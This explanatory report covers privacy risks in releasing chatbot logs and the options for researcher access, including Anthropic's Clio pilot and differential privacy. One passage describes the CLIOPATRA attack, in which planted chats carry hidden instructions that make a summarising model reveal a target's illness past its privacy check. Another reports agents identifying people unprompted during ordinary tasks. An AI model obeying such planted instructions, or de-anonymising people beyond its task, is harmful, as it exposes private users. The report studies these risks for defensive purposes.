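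In the largest test, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to link conversations to each other instead of to names. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, they used WildChat's hashed addresses and browser details together as users' identities. They gave an attacker the older conversations with these identities attached and the newest quarter without them. The attacker's software matched each new conversation to the most similar older one.

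The software was set so that it wrongly matched 10% of users who had no earlier history. At that setting, it linked at least one conversation to the right history for up to about 10% of returning WildChat users, compared with at most 1% for random guessing. On SWE-chat, the collection of coding sessions, it succeeded for 50% to 75% of about 30 returning developers. The developers had more sessions each, and there were far fewer people to confuse them with.

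With a 10% error rate, the attack produces many false matches. If 1,000 of 6,000 users had an earlier history, it would link 100 of them correctly and wrongly match 500 of the others. Even so, a publisher who deletes the hashed addresses can't assume that the conversations can no longer be linked. Rewriting the messages to disguise their style made little difference, partly because the attacker needs only one recognisable conversation per person.

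### Guessing traits from what remains

A reader who can't name a user can still guess personal details about them. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, measured how often such guesses are right. People in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories and answered a survey, so the team could check guesses against true answers for 1,057 users. A language model removed every message in which it found users describing their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then guessed each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

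The team scored the guesses with F1, which is calculated like this:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the model said a user was a woman, it was right 76% of the time, but it recognised only 50% of the women. That gives an F1 of about 0.6. F1 is always closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't get a high score by being good at only one of them. The overall scores average the groups by size:

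| Trait | Model's F1 | F1 from always guessing the largest group | Group it recognised least often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 | Users in Pakistan, 53% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 | Women, 50% |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 | People aged 45 or over, none of 59 |

For most users whose country or gender the model guessed correctly, the first 5% of the chat history was enough. Chat histories were also about as revealing as search histories, the kind of data that AOL published. For 212 Indian users who had donated both, ChatGPT logs were better for guessing age and education, and Google searches were better for guessing religion and income.

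The country score is less impressive than it looks, partly because writing in Portuguese reveals most Brazilians' country. The filter also didn't target place names. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed these separately, but their methods section describes that step only as a way of counting disclosures. If the names stayed in, a question about traffic in Lagos would have been enough to identify the user's country.

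Knowing someone's country and gender shortens the list of candidates for the next step, though it doesn't identify them on its own. Personal details can also do harm without a name. Depending on where someone lives, revealing their sexuality or religion may be dangerous, and a guess about the person behind a known user number applies to everything else under that number.

Wrong guesses follow a pattern and do a different kind of harm. The model tended to label people who asked technical questions as male, people who wrote fluent English as American, and people with modern interests as young. When it named a country outside the four in the study, that country was the United States or Britain in 113 of 124 cases. An advertiser or employer relying on such guesses could treat a female engineer in Lahore as an American man. The mistake would give her some protection from an attacker, who would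 be looking for the wrong person, but such mistakes would also distort research on the released logs. A study that labelled users this way would undercount women who program and might wrongly conclude that chatbots rarely fail them.

### A test to run before release

Most of the tests above came after publication, when the publisher could do little about the results. A publisher can run its own test first, on the exact version it plans to release. Here is a possible plan for a collection with 200,000 users:

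| Part of the test | Plan |
|---|---|
| Attackers | A stranger with a strong search agent, an acquaintance who knows three facts about the user, and a researcher who isn't trying to identify anyone |
| Outside data | The open web, professional profiles, and other public chat collections that may include the same people |
| Linked sessions | One conversation at a time, then everything under one user number, then everything that software can link from the text |
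| Budget | $20 and one hour of computer time per user |
| Stopping rule | End a search after four runs, or earlier if two runs in a row produce no new candidate |

Each type of attacker needs a separate test. A stranger has to find the nurse's name, but her colleague already knows it and only has to find her conversation. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for attackers like the colleague. The researchers take three facts from an original record, reword them, and have software look for the matching record in the cleaned dataset. They then measure how much else the attacker learns from it. In patient descriptions from medical exam questions, a commercial redaction tool failed to protect 74% of the information. The researchers warn that a bad score proves the cleaning failed, but that cleaning with a good score may still fail against other attacks.

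The third attacker is on the list because agents sometimes identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables with one person in common and an ordinary task, such as finding which customers spend the most. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 46 of 60 cases, and GPT-5 did so in 8. A researcher who gives released logs to an agent could therefore learn someone's name without trying to.

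A model that refuses to identify people can make a dataset look safe. Wen and Li told their models not to identify anyone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then gave no correct names. But the right name had appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. Testers should therefore use models that will try to identify people, including some with downloadable weights, and check what each model found as well as what it answered.

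The testers' budget should exceed the cost of published attacks. Li spent under 50 cents per interview, and Lermen and colleagues spent $1 to $4 per profile. Trying all 200,000 users at 50 cents each would cost $100,000, so most attackers would screen the collection cheaply and spend their money on the promising cases, as Li did when she cut 125 interviews to 24. The testers should spend part of their budget the same way, looking for unusual jobs, long histories and pasted documents.

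They also need a random sample to estimate how common identification is, because the promising cases show only how bad the worst outcome is. Suppose 300 randomly chosen users agree to take part and give their names to someone outside the attacking team, who checks the team's answers. If the attackers identify none of them, the true rate is probably below 1%, but up to 2,000 of the 200,000 users could still be identifiable. People who agree to take part may also be less private or have less to hide than those who decline, so the result is only a rough guide.

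The publisher can count false identifications by adding invented conversations that have no real author, because any name the attackers give for one of these is wrong. Without these decoys, a team that names 12 people cannot tell how many names it would have given even if there were no real authors to find.

The publisher should decide before the test what result would stop the release. If it is relying on the text being anonymous, one confirmed identification should be enough to stop it, at least until the publisher has found the cause and removed similar cases throughout the collection. If users knowingly agree to publication, the publisher could accept a low rate of identification, provided it tells them the rate before they decide. After any fix, it should repeat the test on different users, because it has already fixed the problems found in the first group.

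The test carries its own risks. Testers may learn the names of people who didn't volunteer, or wrongly connect a stranger to someone's medical history. They should work on a closed system and delete the names after scoring. Searches also send details from the conversations to a search company, so the publisher needs the company's agreement not to keep them. The published result should describe the attackers and the error rates without giving examples that others could trace.

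### Text that stays public while models improve

A dataset that passes the test today may fail it later. On the 143 interviews in Wen and Li's comparison, before any masking, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 named the right person in 42.0% of cases. Given the same text, GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 did so in 95.1% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, identifying most of the people the older model had missed. GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model, so age doesn't explain the whole difference, and Wen and Li had chosen interviews in which at least one model could identify the person.

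The outside data also grows. Li left one scientist out of her count because the project in the interview seemed to still be under review at a journal. Once the paper appears, the same search could find its authors, even though the interview hasn't changed. The nurse could also become identifiable if her clinic put its old newsletters online.

A publisher should report the date of its test and the models it used, and repeat the test when much stronger models come out. If a later test shows that people can be identified, the publisher can take down its own copy of an open release, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can still run the new model on it.

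## Choosing between open text and more limited access

A publisher who can't be sure a collection will stay safe for years can still offer researchers something less than the full text. The options differ in how much researchers can learn and how much harm follows if the protection fails.

### Six options compared

There are three other options besides open release, gated release and aggregate access. A secure research environment is a closed computer system where approved researchers can read and analyse the text but can take out only results that someone has checked. In a donation scheme, users give researchers their own logs. Synthetic logs are conversations that a model generates to resemble real ones.

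| Option | Can researchers read the text? | Can they choose their questions? | Can they find rare cases? | Can others check the result? | If protection fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Yes | Yes | If the collection is large and the publisher left them in | Anyone can | Strangers may keep copies for good |
| Gated release | Yes | Within the agreement | As above | Other approved users can | The publisher knows whom to ask for deletion, but one leak makes the text public |
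| Secure environment | Yes, on the host's computers | If the host approves the project | Yes, if it holds enough production data | Other approved users can | The host can end access, but can't erase what someone has read |
| Aggregate access | No | If the data holder agrees to run them | Poorly, since software drops small groups | They can check the arithmetic but not the labels | Usually a few facts about a few people get out |
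| User donation | Yes | Yes, and they can survey the donors too | Only among people who donate | Depends on how the team stores the text | Complete histories may get out |
| Synthetic logs | Only invented text | Yes | Poorly | Anyone can | Real details may turn up in the invented text |

A team that collects logs through donation must still choose one of the other arrangements for sharing them. A gated release puts copies on other people's computers, while the host of a secure environment keeps the only copy.

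Aggregate access is weakest for studying rare behaviours. If software drops every group with fewer than 50 conversations, a behaviour in a sample of 250,000 must occur at least once in 5,000 conversations to appear. The data holder can get around this by searching all its traffic for likely cases and sampling only from those.

### How Anthropic Insights works

The best-documented system for aggregate access is Anthropic Insights, which the company called Clio until 2026. Suppose a researcher wants to know what housing problems people bring to Claude. The system works in five steps:

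1. The researcher writes a question, which Anthropic calls a facet. It can be open-ended, such as "What housing problem does the user describe?", or have a fixed set of answers.
2. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers the question, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. For the tenant with the damp flat, it might write "wants a firmer letter to a landlord about damp".
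3. Software groups similar open-ended answers, counts answers from a fixed set, and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group, along with contrasting answers from other groups, and writes a title and a short description.
5. Another model rates the description's privacy from 1 to 5. Descriptions that score 1 or 2 are unacceptable.

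The researcher receives the descriptions, the size of each group, and tables that combine questions, which show, for example, how many of the housing conversations were also high-stakes. Anthropic stresses that the descriptions are interpretations. Two runs on the same conversations will produce different groups, and each conversation goes into only one group per question, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

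### The 2026 pilot

In February 2026 Anthropic began working with three outside groups, all of which it already knew. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. Anthropic paid for the runs, which used conversations from April and May.

| Group | Sample | Subject | Early results | Open-ended categories altered or removed |
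|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people work with AI | People directed the work in 72% of conversations | 1.9% |
| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people feel while using Claude | People were more positive when Claude was warm | 3.33% |
| METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | How much time coding agents save | Newer models seem to save more time | 1.8% |

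None of the groups saw any Claude conversations. Each submitted its questions, tried them on WildChat, revised them, and sent them to Anthropic's legal and privacy teams. Anthropic then ran the questions on Claude conversations, and its staff read every category before giving the groups the results.

The contracts let Anthropic object on only four grounds: user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, confidential business information, and the accuracy of the research. Otherwise the groups could publish whatever they found, including results that embarrassed the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the groups described its method. It also published the data each group received, so others can analyse it.

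Anthropic says that it shared most categories describing misuse and withheld only those that revealed how users had got around its safeguards. It gave a reason each time. The withheld categories covered between 2.96% and 4.28% of conversations, depending on the study, but someone studying jailbreaks would need exactly these categories. The Stanford paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, describes the removed conversations differently, as the fewer than 5% that broke Anthropic's usage policies. Anyone estimating misuse from the Stanford data would need to know which description is right.

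Stanford's paper came out in November 2026 and is the fullest result so far. It sorts tasks by how much damage a mistake could do. Of the conversations with a task to assess, 44% were "consequential", meaning that the work affected other people or was hard to undo, and another 12% were "high stakes". Anthropic's summary says that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks. But 34% of conversations had no task to assess, so the two categories make up about 37% of all conversations. Outsiders can catch this kind of slip from published totals, but they can't use those totals to check whether Claude was right to call a particular task consequential.

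### Questions tested on the wrong conversations

Claude's answers depend heavily on how a researcher words the question. Anthropic's staff rewrite their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this on Claude conversations because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat instead.

The Stanford team drew ten WildChat conversations for each question, labelled them by hand and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The labels agreed 56% of the time. The team then reworded the questions until the model labelled all ten conversations for each question correctly. This is a weak test because the team used the same conversations to revise the questions and to check the revisions. Even ten out of ten on fresh conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 74%.

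Some questions that had worked well in practice runs on WildChat produced misleading categories in the real studies, because WildChat's conversations differ from Claude's. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had misled the model.

Some of the errors exaggerate harm. If Claude is asked what it did wrong in a conversation and can't answer "nothing", it will find a fault every time. The instructions for writing descriptions also slightly favour categories that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so a correct answer given without caveats may end up in a category called "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore advises against using open-ended categories to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends questions with fixed answers instead. Its published accuracy figures cover only the topic of a conversation, not judgements about Claude's behaviour or the user's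 mood.

A small set of readable Claude conversations would fix much of this. Anthropic could ask users to donate 1,000 conversations for testing questions and let approved researchers read them in a secure environment. Researchers could then measure the judge's errors and correct for them. For example, if the judge flags 25,000 of 250,000 conversations with 60% precision and 75% recall, then 15,000 of the flags are correct. Those are three quarters of the true cases, so the real number is about 20,000. Volunteers' conversations may be easier or harder to label than other people's, but they would resemble Claude traffic more closely than WildChat does.

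### The audit and an attack it did not cover

Anthropic gave the categories it planned to publish to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The testers had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more available, to identify a user or break the company's privacy rules in some other way. They failed to do either, but they linked one category to a popular open-source project because its description echoed the project's own wording. This exposed nobody, but Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially and make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases.

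The audit assumed an attacker who works only from published results. Anthropic also considered an attacker who plants conversations in the data, and judged this possible but far too difficult to be worth it. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested that attack on a copy of the system that the researchers ran themselves.

The attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's illness. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker plants 49 chats that mention those details and contain hidden instructions for the models. The software should then put the target's chat in the same group. Because the software drops smaller groups, this one survives only if it includes the target's chat. The hidden instructions make the summarising model name the illness in its description of the group.

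The team mixed invented medical chats with 1,000 chats from WildChat. When the attacker answered only if a description revealed the illness, it answered for only 17% of targets against the version built on Claude models, but every answer was right. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from a version built on Qwen models, which Anthropic doesn't use. In a later test with five known symptoms, the privacy-rating model flagged none of the 163 descriptions that had revealed an illness and gave more than half of them the top score.

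Larger samples make the attack much harder. With 100,000 chats, an attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded against the Claude version 2% of the time. Random sampling also makes the attack harder. If Anthropic had drawn 250,000 conversations from a hypothetical 100 million, the target would have had a 1 in 400 chance of being included, and the attacker would have needed to plant about 19,600 chats to get 49 into the sample.

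The attack was therefore probably impractical against the pilot. It would become easier if Anthropic ran studies on a predictable schedule, or if someone involved in a study revealed its questions in advance. Annamalai and colleagues also wrote a version with harmless-looking descriptions that a human reviewer could easily approve, such as a request for a paper on COVID-19 and a named disease. A future audit should let the testers plant conversations.

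Systems that only choose labels from a fixed list are harder to attack this way, because they don't write free text that could reveal a secret. OpenAI sorted conversations into such labels for its research on how people use ChatGPT, and published only results that combined at least 100 users.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what is published, while minimum group sizes and privacy-rating models are rules of thumb.

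Suppose a company reports that 12 conversations from a small town were about bankruptcy. A man who already knows about 11 of them, and suspects that his neighbour wrote the other, now knows that he was right. If the company adds a little random noise to the number, he can't be sure. The rule for how much noise is enough is:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here x is the data, and x′ is the same data with one record added or removed. M is the procedure that turns the data into a published result, and E is any set of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the chance of any result, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions to that limit, such as 1 in 100,000.

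A common type of noise gives these chances when ε is 1 and δ is 0:

| Published number | If the neighbour's conversation is in the data (true count 12) | If it isn't (true count 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 17.0% | 46.2% |
| 12 | 46.2% | 17.0% |
| 13 | 17.0% | 6.3% |

In every row, one chance is e (about 2.7) times the other. If the man thought it equally likely that his neighbour had or hadn't written the conversation, a published 12 would raise his estimate from 50% to 73%. With ε at 0.1, it would rise only to about 52%. With ε at 10, it would rise to more than 99.99%, which gives the neighbour hardly any protection. At an ε of 1, the noise is rarely more than 3 in either direction, which is a large error in a count of 12 but trivial in a count of 12,000.

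This limit applies to a single conversation, so it is weaker for a person who had several. If the neighbour had asked about bankruptcy ten times, removing her would change the count by ten, and the limit for her as a person would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, instead of 2.7. To keep her limit at 2.7, the company must either count only one conversation per user or add about ten times as much noise. A published ε can refer to a conversation or a person, so readers should check which one it covers.

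Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built Urania, a system at Google that resembles Clio but guarantees differential privacy. It groups conversations with a differentially private method and adds noise to the group sizes. For each sampled conversation in a group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model describes the group from its most common keywords without seeing any conversations. The guarantee covers single conversations, and the team leaves protecting all of a user's conversations together to future work.

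In tests on LMSYS-Chat-1M, Urania's privacy guarantee greatly reduced the share of topics it covered. With its weakest privacy setting, Urania covered 72.3% of the topics found by a version without the guarantee. With the strictest, it covered 7.8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting has a total ε of about 5 when keyword selection is included, which allows one conversation to make a result about 148 times as likely. An LLM judge preferred Urania's descriptions to the ordinary ones 62% to 70% of the time, but both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when scored separately.

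Adding noise gives some protection against planted chats even when the formal privacy guarantee is weak. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania built on Claude models, with ε set to 25, which is far too high for a meaningful guarantee. The attacker's answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio.

Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to requests to Nano Banana, Google's image tool, to see what people ask it to make. Broad questions like this suit the method because the noise hardly affects large groups.

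### Synthetic logs

A publisher can also use differential privacy to train a model on private conversations, then release conversations that the model writes. *DP-RFT* (2026) tests a method of this kind on data that includes WildChat, with ε set to 1 in some examples.

Synthetic text can fail to capture how people talk. One of the paper's examples starts from a real meeting transcript full of "um", interruptions and half-finished sentences. Even with no privacy limit, an older method, Aug-PE, produced a speech that opens with "Ladies and Gentlemen". A researcher studying how chatbots handle confused or hesitant users would learn little from text like that.

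The guarantee also keeps most rare cases out of the synthetic logs. If only one person in the data used a certain jailbreak, and the model would never have invented it without that conversation, the chance of the jailbreak appearing in the synthetic logs is at most δ, which might be 1 in 100,000. The same limit protects a patient with an unusual illness, so a publisher can't remove it for jailbreaks and keep it for patients without first separating the two kinds of conversation.

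Synthetic logs are better suited to preparing an analysis. Researchers could use them to write and debug a program, then send it to a company or secure environment to run on real conversations. Researchers shouldn't use synthetic logs to estimate how often a harm occurs unless the publisher has compared the rates in them with the real ones. If the logs were generated without differential privacy, the publisher has to check that the model that generated them hasn't copied passages from real logs.

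### Donated logs

Users can donate their chat histories without the company handing over any data, though donation works better if the company helps. In *Beyond Red Teaming*, the NYU Center for Social Media & Politics proposes that AI companies make it easy for users to send their histories to researchers. Without that help, researchers can use a browser extension that copies chats from the screen, but it takes money and skill to build, barely works on phones and may expose them to legal threats. The center has also found in its work on social media that more people take part when donating is easy, which improves the sample.

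Nicholas likewise wants a "Share your data with researchers" option, and laws that protect researchers who collect chats with users' permission but without the company's. He also proposes reports on how people use AI in areas such as health and education, and trials of direct access for researchers. The Center for Humane Technology imagines a larger, better-run WildChat where people could donate their chats privately by pressing a button.

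Donors can also answer questions about their age, health or loneliness, information that a company's logs rarely contain. But people who donate may differ from other users. A company could reduce this problem by publishing basic statistics on all its users, such as how long they chat and about what. Researchers could then give more weight to donors who resemble under-represented users. This wouldn't correct for differences that nobody can measure, such as donors having fewer conversations they would be ashamed to share.

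Donated chats need to be stripped of identifying details, like any other collection, and stored securely, because they can mention people other than the donor. The NYU center argues that these chats raise few privacy problems because, under OpenAI's terms, users own both their messages and the replies. But owning a chat doesn't resolve what rights the other people mentioned in it have.

Medicine already uses both donation and shared queries. UK Biobank follows the health of half a million volunteers, and approved researchers anywhere in the world can study their data. A similar project for chatbots could follow volunteers over years and compare heavy users who became ill with heavy users who stayed well, a comparison group that the studies of delusions lacked.

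The US FDA monitors drug safety through its Sentinel System, which leaves health records with the hospitals and insurers that hold them. Researchers send in a question and get back only the answers. The Center for Humane Technology wants AI companies to build a similar shared system, so that researchers could ask all of them the same question. For a fair comparison, the companies would have to use the same judge, wording and sampling rules. Otherwise, a higher rate of harmful replies at one company might only mean that its judge was stricter.

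### Legal rights to data in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers some rights to data from very large online services, and it now partly covers a chatbot. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a Very Large Online Search Engine on August 31, 2026. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules.

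Under Article 40(4), researchers who pass a vetting process can request data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to children, mental health and elections. Under Article 40(12), a wider group, including researchers at non-profits, can get data that is publicly accessible on the service. Private conversations aren't publicly accessible, so researchers could get them only under Article 40(4).

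It is still unclear whether ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers ordinary chat. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that many chats never involve a web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision doesn't seem to separate search from chat. Its designation of Snapchat covered the social network but not private messaging. But OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chat could count as one.

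A researcher studying how ChatGPT's search answers treat news sites therefore has a good case for requesting data from January. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using Article 40(4) to study the effect of Google's AI Overviews on news sites. A researcher who wants private chats about suicide has a weaker case, though the subject clearly fits the list of risks. Because data protection law still applies, even a successful request might produce totals or access in a secure environment instead of files to download. ChatGPT's designation does not give anyone a right to Claude's logs.

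Researchers may also be able to get data on AI features inside services that the EU has already designated. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) reports that AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft in 2024 for data on how the public used Copilot.

### Who controls access

The main objection to company-run access is that the company still decides who gets the data. Harrington and Vermeulen looked at six AI developers in 2024 and warned that this control lets a company favour research that suits its priorities or threatens its business less. The Center for Humane Technology adds that researchers need contacts inside the company to request access, must trust that the data is complete, and may hesitate to publish unfavourable findings if they want access again.

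The pilot supports some of this. Anthropic picked groups it knew, ran the system itself and had the final say on which results to share. But the contracts prevented it from blocking findings for being unflattering, and the published data lets other people analyse the results. There is no sign that Anthropic hid embarrassing results, though outsiders couldn't easily tell if a company did, because they don't see the original conversations.

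A company can give outside researchers access and still keep important evidence from readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined, with Anthropic's permission, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had affected its evidence, and readers at least know that something is missing. Every access agreement should include that right.

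Nobody can withdraw text once it is published. This is the usual reply to the gatekeeper objection, and a serious reason not to publish private conversations. It is an argument for keeping text in a controlled place, but the company doesn't have to control that place. A university or public body could host a secure environment, choose projects by published criteria and hear appeals. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend an independently run access programme for the same reason.

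A company that openly releases its own logs still decides which conversations to include. It gives up control only over what researchers do with them afterwards. To check the selection, an independent auditor could draw the random sample from the company's servers, or compare the company's selection with logs that users donate. Either check would work without making the conversations public.

### Three questions and the access they need

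A researcher who wants to know what share of users ask for medical advice, and whether it differs between countries, can use counts instead of the conversations themselves. The company can have a judge assign one conversation per user a label from a fixed list, then add noise to the totals for each country and publish them. To measure the judge's errors, she would also need the results of a hand-labelled test on donated conversations, but someone else could do the labelling. The noise needed for differential privacy would reduce accuracy only slightly, because the groups are large.

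A psychologist might ask whether chatbots become more likely to encourage a delusion as a relationship with a user goes on. He needs complete conversation histories from volunteers, including heavy users who came to no harm, because he can't answer this from totals. Those histories are too revealing for an open or gated release, so they belong in a secure environment. A second team could apply to read them there and check how he labeled them.

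There is a good case for publishing open text to test which moderation filters miss jailbreaks written by real users, because other developers must be able to run the same messages through their own filters. But this test needs far less text than a collection like WildChat contains. A publisher could release 2,000 single messages from users who agreed to it, without the replies, timestamps or user IDs. At a minute each, one person could check them all for private details in about 33 hours, while a million messages would take about eight years of full-time work.
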